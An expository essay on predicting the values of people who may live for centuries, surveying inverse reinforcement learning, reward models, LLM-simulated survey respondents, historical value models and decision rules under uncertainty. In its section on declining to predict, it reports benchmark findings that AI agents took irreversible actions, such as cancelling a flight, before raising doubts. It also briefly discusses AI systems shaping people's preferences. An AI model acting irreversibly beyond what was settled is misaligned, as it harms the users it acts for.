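The difficulty discussed so far is that nobody has observed a life of 300 years. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes another difficulty, which would remain even if researchers had observed thousands of such lives in full.

They study inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program observes what people do and works out what they want. People make mistakes, so the program has to estimate two things at once. One is the reward function $R$, which says how good each action is for the person in each situation. The other is what Armstrong and Mindermann call the planner $p$, which represents how the person turns wants into actions, including all their biases and errors. Together these have to produce the observed behaviour $\pi$:

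$$p(R) = \pi$$

Many pairs of $p$ and $R$ satisfy this equation. Armstrong and Mindermann show that for any reward function, some planner turns it into the observed behaviour.

Imagine a man of 300 who takes a pill every morning that keeps him alive. The following explanations all predict exactly what he does.

| What he wants | How he chooses | What would help him |
|---|---|---|
| To go on living | Well | More pills |
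| To die | He always does the opposite of what would serve him | No more pills |
| Nothing at all | He acts out of fixed habit | Nothing makes any difference |
| To do whatever he happens to be doing, for its own sake | Well | Leaving him to do it |

Watching him for another century or in new situations would not help, because each explanation already predicts everything he will do, and $\pi$ covers every situation he could face. Whatever a helpful program does for him, its choice is at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake under at least one reward function that fits his behaviour.

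Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest of the theories that fit equally well, doesn't help us choose between these explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Reversing both what the man wants and how he chooses leaves his predicted behaviour unchanged and makes the program only slightly longer, so the explanation on which he wants to die is almost as simple as the one on which he wants to live. The last two explanations are simpler still, because they can be copied directly from his behaviour, whereas a realistic account of his wishes and biases would take a long program.

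This part of the argument is less certain than the rest because a program's length depends on the programming language it is written in. Someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation was the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann expect their conclusion to hold in any reasonable language but acknowledge that nobody has settled what "reasonable" means.

Researchers therefore have to add assumptions about what people want or how they choose. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and say that observation alone can't supply them. A common one is that people choose better options more often than worse ones, which rules out the explanation that the man always acts against his own wishes. De Font-Reaulx's assumption that people value many things as means to other ends counts against the explanation that he wants every action for its own sake. If we also treat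 his regrets and his own account of his reasons as evidence, it becomes hard to believe that he wants nothing.

We make such assumptions all the time. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people judge one another to be irrational and often agree about it, which suggests that they share many of the same assumptions. But these judgments come from familiar choices. If a woman of 280 refused to start any friendship that she expected to last less than a century, our shared sense of what is rational would give us little help in deciding whether this was a bias or a reasonable preference.

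### Looking to evolution for assumptions

Some writers on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want, propose evolutionary psychology as a source of the missing assumptions. Natural selection shaped human wants, so a theory of how it did so might explain what people value and why. It might also identify mistakes, such as the craving for sugar and fat, which evolved because both were scarce for our ancestors and now makes many people ill. These writers define human values as the preferences that evolution gave us, including the moral feelings that help groups to cooperate. They propose that advanced AI systems do much of the research needed to describe these preferences in detail.

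We can use the theory to make predictions about long lives. People tend to favour close relatives. A parent shares half their genes with a child, and that share halves on average with each further generation. If everyone in a family has children at 30, a 200-year-old would have living descendants six generations down and share an average of 1/64 of their genes with each. The 200-year-old might take little interest in any one of them because that share is so small. If everyone in the family has two children, though, there are 64 such descendants, and their shares add up to the equivalent of the old person's whole genome. The theory doesn't settle whether the 200-year-old would neglect them as individuals or care deeply about them as a group.

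A more basic problem is that none of our ancestors lived to 200, so natural selection could not have favoured any particular way of feeling at that age. Preferences that appeared at 200 would be by-products of ones that evolved for much shorter lives. Evolutionary theory might help explain them afterwards, but it gives us little reason to expect one by-product over another.

Critics also object that evolved preferences conflict with one another and include hostility to outsiders and a wish to dominate, so somebody has to decide which of them should count. They add that hypotheses about what helped our ancestors are much easier to invent than to test. Armstrong and Mindermann warn against treating irrational behaviour as if it were rational for some ancestral environment, because this wrongly assumes that people want whatever would spread their genes. People who use contraception, for example,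 are not mistaken about what they want.

Supporters of the proposal concede that evolved preferences leave many questions open. They say that where old preferences fit badly with new conditions, people should work out what they would want after further reflection. Most of the difficult questions about a 200-year life would probably have to be settled this way. Evolutionary psychology is more useful for suggesting which ends are likely to last, such as company, status and the welfare of one's children. A forecaster could then put those ends into de Font-Reaulx's formula.

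### Using the models together

Suppose a government wants to know whether healthy people of 150 will want paid work. Work, like retirement, is a bundle of features, so forecasters should first separate earning money, being useful, seeing colleagues and having a reason to get up. They could ask people which of these they would still want if the others came from somewhere else. They could then use De Font-Reaulx's method to estimate how well a job would serve each end at 150, given the pensions, family and health people would have by then. Fitted curves could supply some of the numbers if they use variables such as health, for which 150-year-olds would fall within the range of the data.

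The forecasters should also write down the assumptions behind each prediction and change them one at a time. For example, they might predict that 70% of 150-year-olds would want a job if their ultimate goals stay the same, but only 20% if the wish to be useful fades after a century. The government needs to see both figures, because averaging them to 45% would hide the disagreement and give a figure that neither assumption supports.

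## Testing the model on ages, groups and eras it has not seen

A government given forecasts of both 70% and 20% can't survey 150-year-olds to find out which is right, but it can ask the forecasters to predict the values of existing people who weren't in their model's data. If the model fails on 90-year-olds, it probably shouldn't guide policy for 150-year-olds.

### Hiding the oldest people from the model

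Suppose a survey asks people aged 20 to 105 how much they want to learn new things, on a scale from 0 to 100. Researchers fit their model only to people aged 20 to 79. They then use it to predict the answers of people in their 80s, in their 90s, and aged 100 or over, and compare the predictions with the real answers. Plotting the average error against years past 79 shows how quickly the predictions get worse.

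An error of 9 points means little without two comparisons. One is with a "nothing changes" baseline, which predicts that each person will answer as they did in their 70s or, if the survey has not followed the same people, as people in their 70s answer on average. The other is with how consistently people repeat their own answers when asked again two weeks later. These invented results show what the comparisons might look like, in points of average error.

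| Age group | Model | "Nothing changes" | People's own second answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80s | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| 90s | 9 | 12 | 6 |
| 100 and over | 16 | 15 | 7 |

Here the model does slightly better than the baseline for people in their 80s and clearly better for those in their 90s, but its advantage is gone by age 100. It is hard to tell whether the model is worse than the baseline at that age. If individual errors vary by about 12 points and the survey includes 100 centenarians, each average in the last row is uncertain by more than a point. The survey also leaves out centenarians who could not answer, and the model may do worse for them.

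How often people repeat their own answers is a useful benchmark for a model's accuracy, though a good model can exceed it. Suppose everyone has a settled view on a yes-or-no question but carelessly gives the opposite answer 10% of the time. Two answers from the same person will agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). A model that correctly predicted everyone's settled view would match 90% of their answers.

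Researchers can leave out groups defined by more than age. A healthy 150-year-old would combine great age with good health, so researchers could fit the model to everyone except healthy people over 85, then check whether it predicts that group's values from those of frail old people and healthy younger ones. They could also leave out a whole country or generation. Another test is to fit the model to people aged 20 to 49 and predict the values of people in their 50s, 60s and 70s, since there are plenty of them to check the predictions against.

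Researchers should test the model on centenarians last, and only once. If they adjust the model after seeing its errors on this group and then retest it on the same people, they are fitting it to those people.

The oldest person in this survey is 26 years beyond the data used to fit the model. A 200-year-old would be 121 years beyond it. Extending the plot of errors to age 200 doesn't help, because that is another extrapolation. Suppose the error is 5 points at the edge of the data and 10 points 25 years further on. If it grows in a straight line, it will be about 29 points for a 200-year-old. If it doubles every 25 years, it will be about 143 points, on a scale that goes up to 100. Halfway through those first 25 years, the two projections differ by less than half a point, so they would be hard to tell apart in the test. Two rules that agree at every observed age, like the ones about friendship,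 would also get the same score.

### Telling change from noise

A person's answers at 70 and 80 can differ because their values have changed or because they answer carelessly. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) measured how much people's moral choices vary within about two weeks. Participants chose which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney, given eight facts about each, such as how many years of life the patient would gain and how much they used to drink. In that time, 404 people completed three to five sessions of 60 choices each. Six cases came up twice in every session.

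On average, people changed their answer to a repeated case 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the case. They changed more often when a case involved more trade-offs. Models fitted separately to each person's choices in each session agreed slightly less the further apart the sessions were (a correlation of −0.12). Predictions were wrong 5 to 16 percentage points more often for the least stable participants than for the most stable.

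Repeating a case within a session gives researchers a way to estimate how much of this is noise, since few people change their values in half an hour. Suppose two answers from the same session disagree with probability $d$ and two answers from different sessions disagree with probability $b$. If carelessness is equally common throughout, the share of people who really changed sides between sessions is

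$$c = \frac{b - d}{1 - 2d}$$

With answers to repeated questions disagreeing 10% of the time within sessions and 18% of the time between them, 10% of people changed sides. The same calculation would work for interviews ten years apart if each interview repeated some of its questions.

A real change in someone's choices may not reflect a change in values. Many of the more consistent participants relied on fewer facts about the patients in later sessions. They may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have been tired and looked for a shortcut. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell which from choices alone and need to ask people for their reasons. This matters for predicting values in very long lives because a 95-year-old who stops choosing anything new may be content with what they have or may just lack energy. Only contentment would be likely to apply to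 a healthy person of 200.

### Reward models and unfamiliar preferences

Most tests of preference models on unfamiliar cases involve reward models, which developers train on human comparisons to score how much people would like a piece of text. These tests use chatbot answers, but they show how well current methods predict preferences that differ from those in the training data.

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested whether reward models can adapt to what a particular user wants. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four answers in different styles, then wrote a request to suit each answer. For the task of defining armed robbery, they matched a short, formal answer with a request for a precise legal definition, and a long, casual answer with a request for help explaining the term to teenagers at a safety workshop. A reward model succeeds only if it scores the matching answer above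 the other three, so random guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

The best of the 24 reward models was right 49.27% of the time. When the models chose between only two answers, where guessing gives 50%, the best score was 69.97%. The model that scored 49.27% ranked the four answers in the same order for all three wordings of a request only 16% of the time. Another model, which scored 49.16%, did so 58% of the time.

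The test covers style rather than deeper values, and people might have written different requests. But the requests said fairly plainly what the user wanted. A reward model that often misses a stated wish for simple language may not make good use of the fact that a user is 200 years old, because it would have to infer from that fact what the user wants.

Testing a reward model on new examples from the collection it was trained on can hide weaknesses that appear on other collections. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on human preferences, used it to label more examples, and trained a larger model on those labels. This imitates a future in which AI systems are more capable than the people who supervise them. The larger model often did better than the small one on familiar examples. In one case it gained 3.1 percentage points on the collection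 it was trained on, but nothing on another collection that also dealt with harmless answers.

The researchers suspected that training on one collection overwrites general knowledge the larger model already had. Their remedy, called ANCHOR, keeps an untouched copy of that model and penalises the trained version for drifting away from it. Training then minimises

$$L = L_{\text{preferences}} + \lambda L_{\text{drift}}$$

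where the first term measures how badly the model matches the labels and the second measures how far its internal activity has moved from the copy's. The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. A weak penalty worked best, because a strong one kept the model from learning the new preferences.

In one experiment, the researchers trained the larger model on HelpSteer3, a collection of preferences about helpful answers, and tested it on a similar collection from Anthropic.

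| How the larger model was trained | Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | Accuracy on Anthropic's collection |
|---|---|---|
| Small model's labels for HelpSteer3 | 75.7% | 54.4% |
| The same labels, with ANCHOR | 77.6% | 61.2% |
| Original labels for HelpSteer3 | 79.3% | 61.0% |
| Original labels for Anthropic's collection | – | 72.6% |

ANCHOR helped, but the model still did far worse than one trained on Anthropic's own collection. With a different pair of models and the same two collections, ANCHOR lowered accuracy on Anthropic's collection from 59.4% to 56.8%.

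Across all tests on unfamiliar collections, models trained with ANCHOR were on average 5.5 points less accurate than models trained on the right collection. Le and colleagues attribute 5.2 of those points to the change of collection and only about 0.2 to the small model's poor labels. Similarly, more careful surveys of people under 80 would give better labels but might do little to improve predictions for people of 200.

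### Simulated old people

Centenarians are rare and interviews tire them, so researchers may be tempted to have a language model answer for them. Li, Rettinger and Beyer tested this idea on younger and older adults in France, Italy, Poland and Sweden (*Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?*, 2026). In a 2022 survey, people answered three questions about loneliness, scored from 3 to 9 in total. In all four countries, people aged 18 to 34 were lonelier on average than those aged 65 or over.

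The researchers then had three language models answer the same questions as if they were a person of a given age and country. These were the average scores for Poland.

| | Aged 18 to 34 | Aged 65 or over | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the survey | 5.38 | 4.27 | −1.1 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 4.90 | 6.27 | +1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 5.61 | 6.00 | +0.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 4.37 | 3.74 | −0.6 |

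Mistral's model predicted that older people would be the lonelier group in three countries, and OpenAI's predicted this in two, regardless of how the researchers worded the introduction. Both models overestimated older people's loneliness in every country, by 0.6 to 2 points. DeepSeek's model ranked the two groups correctly in every country but underestimated the loneliness of both. In France it underestimated both by nearly the same amount, so its estimate of the age difference was almost exactly right even though both scores were too low.

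The models did better when the researchers asked them to estimate how loneliness scores were distributed among older people than when they answered as an older person. OpenAI's model averaged 5.19 when it played an older person in France, well above the true average of 4.06, but it estimated the group's average at 3.99. Li and colleagues say the exaggerated loneliness fits a common stereotype of old age, though their experiment can't show that the stereotype is the cause. They also grouped everyone aged 65 to 100 together, so the results don't show how well the models would imitate centenarians.

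Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, point out that describing someone as "65 years old" may lead a language model to treat the person as retired, less healthy or on a lower income. Researchers who change only the age in the description may therefore be changing all of these at once. No real person has lived to 200, so the model's answers for someone "200 years old" might be based on fiction, or on text about frail people of 95. Researchers could test for this by describing the person's health, work and family in full and seeing whether changing the age still changes the model's answers.

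More information about a real person might also reduce stereotyping. Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, used a Dutch panel that questions the same people year after year. They gave language models facts about each person and that person's answers from before 2023, then had the models predict the person's later answers. In one of the two tasks, covering 500 people, a GPT model matched 47.8% of answers exactly when given no information about the person. It matched 50.7% when given their age, income and household, and 53.1% when also given a summary of their past answers and the most relevant of those answers.

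Accuracy was similar across age groups, which is mildly encouraging for predictions about older people. The models did better on questions about family, politics and religion than on those about social life and leisure. They did worst for people with unusual patterns of answers, and the first 200-year-olds may well be unusual. The models were also tested on predictions only a year or two ahead. In the task that produced those percentages, they predicted answers to surveys that the panel repeats, but were given only people's answers to one-off surveys. The results therefore don't show whether the models would beat a baseline that assumes nothing changes and repeats each person's last answer.

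A digital twin is a language model that uses data about a real person to answer as that person would. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) reports that one set of twins based on more than 500 answers per person predicted further answers with 71.7% accuracy, about 88% of the rate at which people repeated their own answers. But when the researchers used these twins to reconstruct 12 behavioural studies, they found that the twins could reproduce average effects while giving little information about which people differed from the average.

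Digital twins can predict a group's averages accurately without predicting each person's answers, because averages don't depend on who gave which answer. If we shuffled the twins' answers at random among 2,000 people, every average would stay the same, but we could no longer use the answers to learn about any particular person. A set of twins could therefore correctly predict that 40% of 90-year-olds want to learn something new, yet not help us predict whether Ruth will be one of them.

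Lee and Wang (2026), in *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?*, found a similar contrast. They gave three language models a real person's answers to one personality or values questionnaire and had them fill in another as that person. The models were fairly good at reproducing which traits tend to go together, but their scores for individuals correlated with the real scores at only 0.15 to 0.21 on average. Giving one of the models answers to 14 questionnaires raised the correlation to 0.42. Lee and Wang also cite a large evaluation in which digital twins correlated only weakly with people's real answers, differed too little from one another and showed an ideological bias.

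Twins can also be more sensible than the people they represent. In a scenario Zhang and Ma used, about 45% of people typically refuse a vaccine, but fewer than 10% of the twins refused it with each of the five language models they report. A simulated 200-year-old might likewise be more sensible than a real one.

### Patients who cannot say what they want

Hospitals have a practical use for such predictions when a patient can't speak. A review by Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler found that relatives correctly guess a patient's wishes about 68% of the time. In 2007 the three researchers proposed a simple patient preference predictor, which assumed that everyone would want a treatment with at least a 1% chance of leaving them able to reason, remember and communicate. This rule predicted the choices people had made in earlier surveys about as accurately as relatives did. In 2024 Earp and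 colleagues proposed a more personal version, a language model trained on the patient's own writings and records.

The rule uses no information about the individual and does well because most people give similar answers to these questions. Its success is partly a reason to be cautious about high test scores. A more elaborate predictor should have to beat this rule, just as a model of ageing should have to beat the prediction that nothing changes.

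The people in those surveys were also only imagining the illness, as in most studies of relatives' guesses. Researchers could get closer to patients' actual wishes by making predictions for people who are temporarily unable to speak, such as those on a ventilator, and checking the predictions with them after they recover. This would leave out patients who never recover, whose wishes might differ.

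### Predicting a later century from an earlier one

Values also change between generations, and historical records allow tests over much longer periods than surveys do. If a model trained only on nineteenth-century data could predict what people valued in the twentieth, we would have some reason to trust its predictions about larger changes than those that come with a few decades of ageing.

In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) further trained two sizes of Llama 3, a modern language model, on historical texts. They made a separate model of each size for every century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first, 18 in all. They measured each model's values with questions about moral dilemmas and views of the world, then tested whether an algorithm that had seen the earlier centuries could anticipate the later ones.

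Their extrapolation algorithm treats the preferences of each century, $\omega_1, \omega_2, \ldots$, as a series of numbers and continues it by requiring that

$$\nabla^M \omega = 0$$

Here $\nabla$ means the difference between one century and the one before, and $M$ is how many times the algorithm takes differences. With $M = 2$, the algorithm repeats the latest change, so if support for some practice went from 20 to 30, it predicts 40 for the next century. With $M = 3$, it also continues any speeding up or slowing down.

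Qiu and colleagues got mixed results when they tested whether extrapolation anticipates later values better than methods that only keep up with the current century. With one standard way of training on preferences, the best extrapolating method scored 29.5 and the best non-extrapolating one 23.3. With another, extrapolation scored 31.3 and a method that only keeps up scored 31.7, the highest score in the test. The researchers call these results exploratory and say their historical models have only a limited ability to reflect how values actually changed.

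Using Llama 3 is also a problem because it was trained on a great deal of modern text before any text from the thirteenth century. A historical model built on it may "predict" the abolition of slavery because its training data described it. Telling an ordinary chatbot to forget everything after 1930 doesn't reliably solve this.

Other researchers therefore train models from scratch on old text alone. One of the largest is Talkie, which has 13 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and learned only from English-language books, newspapers and other documents published before 1930. For *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) wrote 866 questions to test how well such models represent the period from 1831 to 1930. They took nearly all the correct answers from texts of the time. One question asks how an Indian nationalist historian in 1922 would have judged the British politician Thomas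 Macaulay's importance to Western education in India. The historian's answer was that Indians had introduced such education themselves before Macaulay wrote about it.

Talkie was the best of seven models at recognising which answers were likely. On questions with missing words or sentences, it chose correctly 39.5% of the time, compared with 10.8% for a modern model more than five times its size. But models trained only on old text could not compete with commercial ones at writing their own answers. Underwood and colleagues found no model that was fully convincing about the past.

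A model that represents the values of 1930 well may still fail to predict those of 1970. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) studied how talking to Talkie affects people today. The researchers randomly assigned 240 people to chat with either Talkie or a modern model and guess its moral judgments. Before the chat, both groups thought that people 100 years ago had valued kindness and honesty more than people do now. Among those who talked to Talkie, the average rating of people 100 years ago fell from 5.49 to 4.66 on a seven-point scale, and the belief in moral decline disappeared. In the other group, the rating barely changed. The experiment shows that a model trained on old text can change people's views of the past, but it didn't test whether the model could forecast later values, or even whether its judgments matched those of people in 1930.

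Some of the materials would suit a forecasting test, however. In 1936, pollsters asked Americans whether they approved of a married woman earning money if her husband could support her, and later surveys repeated the question for decades. Researchers could ask Talkie what share of Americans would approve in 1950, 1970 and 1990, then compare its estimates with the polls. The baseline would again be no change, in this case from the 1936 figure. The test would need many such questions, including some on which opinion hardly moved, because a model that always predicted more liberal views would score well on a list of famous reforms. The researchers should also settle the wording in advance, because they know how opinion changed and could otherwise keep rewording a question until the model gave the right answer.

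### A test using lives that have already become longer

The closest historical precedent for radical longevity is the rise in life expectancy. Most of the early rise came from fewer deaths in childhood, which did little to extend the time old people had left. More recently, old people have gained years too. A 65-year-old American could expect to live about 14 more years in 1950 and nearly 20 in 2019.

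The gain in life expectancy partly separates the effects of age and time left to live, which usually change together. Americans with about 14 years left were around 65 in 1950 and around 73 in 2019. Suppose that in 1950, 65-year-olds scored 60 on how much they prioritized emotional closeness, and 73-year-olds, who then had about 10 years left, scored 65. If this priority depends on age, 73-year-olds in 2019 should still score 65, but if it depends on time left, they should score 60, as 65-year-olds did in 1950.

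Researchers would fit both rules to surveys from the 1950s and publish the predictions before looking at the later answers. A third prediction could come from a language model trained only on text from 1950 or earlier. The baseline would again be that nothing changes. Here that baseline gives the same prediction as the age rule, so the test would show directly whether accounting for time left improves the prediction.

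But much else changed between 1950 and 2019, including pensions, divorce and the telephone, and any of these could move a score by five points. Comparing countries would help, because life expectancy in old age rose early in some countries and late in others, and for older men in Russia it barely rose between the 1960s and the early 2000s. If time left is the cause, priorities should have shifted in each country as life expectancy in old age rose there. Researchers would also have to limit how many models they try, so that a useless one doesn't pass by luck.

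A pass would be good evidence that the model works for people who have a few more years left than their parents had at the same age. It wouldn't show that the model works for people who have already lived longer, because a 73-year-old in 2019 had lived as long as a 73-year-old in 1950. Boredom or forgetting that sets in after 150 years would not appear in the data. A failure might be more informative, because if a rule based on time left goes wrong when people gain about five years, it seems hard to trust for Ruth, who has 400 years left at 60.

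## Making decisions when the prediction cannot be checked

Ruth's lawyer has to draft the peat-bog trust this year, although nobody will find out for almost two centuries what Ruth values at 250. A ministry writing pension law for people who may live to 300 has the same problem, as does any AI system that advises it. They could decline to predict, ask the people concerned, or look for an arrangement that works acceptably under every plausible forecast. They could also keep the arrangement reversible, or extend it in stages and measure people's values again at each stage.

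### Recognising an unfamiliar case

To know when to decline, a forecaster has to notice that a case is out-of-distribution. One way is to measure how far it lies from the data. A common measure, the Mahalanobis distance, counts in standard deviations and allows for variables that tend to go together:

$$d = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)}$$

Here $x$ is the new case, $\mu$ is the average of the data, and $\Sigma$ measures how much the variables vary and how closely they are related. Suppose that age in a survey averages 50 with a standard deviation of 20, health averages 70 points with a standard deviation of 15, and the two have a correlation of −0.8. A 90-year-old who scores 40 for health is at a distance of 2.1, which is fairly ordinary. A 90-year-old who scores 100 is at a distance of 6.3, which is unusual even if the survey includes other 90-year-olds and other people who score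 100.

Relying on distance can cause both false alarms and missed cases. A detector that uses age would flag every question about a 200-year-old, even whether they want a scorpion in the bedroom. A detector that uses only age and health would not flag Ruth at 60, because neither shows that she has 400 years left.

Another way is to fit several models and see how much their predictions differ. The models usually have the same design but start from different random settings. They tend to agree where data are plentiful, because they all fit the same observations, and may differ where data are sparse. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports that ten reward models trained in the same way still disagreed about the same answers, so disagreement carries some information. But *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a paper on engineering simulations, points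 out that this method never compares the new case with the data. It works only if the models happen to respond differently to unfamiliar cases.

Models may not disagree more when their predictions get worse. Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, used three models to predict how a block moves when a simulated robot pushes it. On a slippery floor, the prediction error rose to 2.79 times its usual size, but disagreement between the models fell by about a quarter. A change in the lighting, which did not affect how anything moved, raised disagreement more than any change in friction did. The only sign that the floor had changed was how the block had responded to earlier pushes. The models made little use of this information, so they all made similar mistakes.

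### Models that share a wrong assumption

The made-up friendship survey shows how models of human values could fail in the same way. Suppose ten teams each survey a different sample, and all assume that interest in new friends depends on years lived. For a healthy 200-year-old with 100 years left, their predictions all fall between −105 and −95. If interest really depends on time left, the right answer is 115, and every team is wrong by at least 210 points.

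Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give the mathematics. They split each model's error into a part $c$ that all the models share and a part $u$ that belongs to that model alone. If these parts are independent, then with $J$ models

$$\text{Var(average error)} = \text{Var}(c) + \frac{\text{Var}(u)}{J}, \qquad \text{expected disagreement} = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\text{Var}(u)$$

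Adding models reduces the effect of $u$ but does not reduce $c$, and $c$ does not appear in the formula for disagreement. Afrin and Shihab prove that no one can detect a shared error from the models' scores alone. If every score is 5 points too high, the scores look the same as they would if the true value were 5 points higher. Detecting the error requires an outside check or a further assumption, and there is no outside check yet for lives of 200 years.

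Language models often make the same errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, but the best single model was right on 90.5%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to share more of their errors, so using better models may not prevent shared errors.

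Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had pairs of models judge whether claims were true. In the worst case, 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false. Choosing the two models from different families made little difference. The researchers also tested asking about both a claim and its opposite, a check that doesn't require knowing the right answers. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. In the models' written answers, this check exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors. It can't expose a consistent mistake, such as when two models always accept that old people are lonelier than young people and always reject the opposite.

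There is therefore good reason to distrust a forecast when models disagree widely, but little reason to trust it just because they agree. Comparing models is more useful when they include some with rival assumptions. For example, adding the time-left rule to the ten teams' models would widen the range of predictions from 10 points to 220.

### Declining to predict

Language models often answer questions that the evidence doesn't settle. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, 2026) tested four models from 2025 by giving them a person's ranking of single items and asking which of two bundles the person would prefer. Often the ranking did not determine the answer. The models almost always picked the bundle with the single best item, even when that bundle held nothing else and the other held 20 items, and they seldom mentioned that this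 was an assumption. Offering "not enough information" as an answer helped in some tasks, but one model then chose it even for questions that had an answer.

A system that can act should also raise any doubts before it acts. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026) tested 17 models on pairs of nearly identical tasks, where the model should carry out one task and decline or query the other. The best model handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs. Some models took an irreversible step before noticing the problem, such as cancelling a flight before finding that the rebooking instructions were contradictory. The equivalent for Ruth would be a system that sets up an irrevocable trust and then reports doubts about whether she will want it.

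A ministry that declines to predict still has to make decisions. If it makes no forecast about 150-year-olds, they will remain under the existing pension law, which was written for people who die at about 85. Declining to predict works best when it is limited to the doubtful questions and someone has chosen what will happen in the meantime.

### Asking without steering

Ruth's lawyer can ask her what she wants now and ask again every 20 years. This respects her right to decide and gradually replaces predictions with her actual views. But repeated questions can affect the answers.

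*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people partly form their preferences while answering questions about them. For example, people like a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than its death rate, even if the two figures mean the same thing. People also tend to value an option more after choosing it. An AI system that asks Ruth every month whether she still cares about bogs might keep the interest alive or make her sick of the subject. Researchers could measure this effect by asking some people every year and others once a decade, then comparing the two groups' answers in the tenth year.

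Kanwal and Tran think AI systems will inevitably influence what people want, so they propose five limits on that influence. Their model builds on Carroll and colleagues' work on changeable preferences by adding the person's beliefs and the way the system presents choices. Under their proposal, a system should try to improve the person's well-being within those limits.

| Limit | What it requires | Difficulty in a very long life |
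|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | The system does not create too much conflict between a person's immediate wants, goals, identity and values | Nobody knows how much conflict is normal over centuries |
| Reflective endorsement | The person approves of the result afterwards | Ruth at 460 may approve of something that Ruth at 250 hated |
| Bounded influence | The person's preferences stay close to a baseline, such as what they would have been without the system | Nobody knows how they would have developed |
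| Epistemic integrity | The system does not increase factual errors that affect preferences | There are no facts yet about being 300 |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | The less certain the system is about what the person wants, the more it keeps their options open | Some options are expensive to keep open |

The limit on influence adds up, over time, the gap $\Delta_t$ between the person's expected preferences with the system and at the baseline, and requires that

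$$\sum_t \Delta_t \le B$$

where $B$ is a fixed budget. With one step a year and a budget of 50, a system could leave someone 2 points from the baseline for 25 years. Over 400 years, the same budget allows an average gap of only an eighth of a point. Someone would have to choose a new budget for long lives, and estimating the gap would require the very prediction that nobody can check. Kanwal and Tran also acknowledge that doing nothing is a poor baseline when existing preferences are harmful, as in addiction.

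The framework is presented as a sketch, with the budget, the measure of distance and the baseline left for others to choose. Keeping options open is the most useful of the five limits here, because it is designed for cases where predictions are unreliable.

Even a system that stays within the limits has to decide which changes to follow. Keswani and colleagues argue that this depends on what caused the change. A system should follow a change that reflects careful thought, but it might ignore one that occurs because the person has stopped considering all the information.

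### Doing acceptably under every surviving forecast

When several models pass every available test, a decision-maker can look for an option that is acceptable under all of them. Philosophers call this robust satisficing, and Mogensen and Thorstad discuss how to formulate and justify it. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) applies a related method to climate policy, comparing policies across many economic models without needing to assign each model a probability.

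One forecast might be that 70% of healthy 150-year-olds will want a job, and another that only 20% will. These invented scores, from 0 to 10, show how well three pension laws would suit people if each forecast were correct.

| Law | If 70% want a job | If 20% want a job |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent retirement at 65 | 2 | 9 |
| No pension for healthy people | 9 | 1 |
| Several ten-year pensions, taken at any age | 7 | 6 |

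If a score of 5 is acceptable, only the third law is acceptable under both forecasts, so the ministry doesn't have to decide which forecast is more likely. If it did assign probabilities, the third law would still have the highest average score as long as the first forecast's probability was between 38% and 71%.

This method depends on which models the ministry includes and what it counts as acceptable. Under a third forecast, in which long pensions make people miserable, the third law might score 3, leaving no acceptable law. Adding more models makes it more likely that no law will be acceptable.

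### Keeping the choice reversible

Suppose an arrangement will run for five terms of 20 years. A permanent version yields 10 per term if the forecast of people's values is right and −10 if it is wrong. If $p$ is the chance that the forecast is right, the expected total is

$$50p - 50(1-p) = 100p - 50$$

A renewable version costs 1 per term to review. If the forecast is right, it yields 9 per term, or 45 in all. If the forecast is wrong, it yields −11 in the first term, and then the review corrects the mistake and each of the other four terms yields 9, for a total of 25. The expected total is

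$$45p + 25(1-p) = 20p + 25$$

The permanent version does better only if $p$ is above 93.75%. At 70% confidence, its expected total is 20, compared with 39 for the renewable version. For Ruth's 400 years, or 20 terms, the threshold is about 95%.

The renewable version loses some of its advantage if correction is slow.

| How long a mistake lasts | Renewable total if the forecast is wrong | Confidence needed to prefer permanence |
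|---|---|---|
| One term | 25 | 94% |
| Two terms | 5 | 92% |
| Three terms | −15 | 88% |
| Four terms | −35 | 75% |
| All five terms | −55 | Any |

In the last row, the reviews never correct anything, so they only add to the burden. That could happen if people become so used to a bad arrangement that they stop objecting. But imperfect reviews can still be worth having. If each one has a 50% chance of catching a mistake, the threshold is about 92%.

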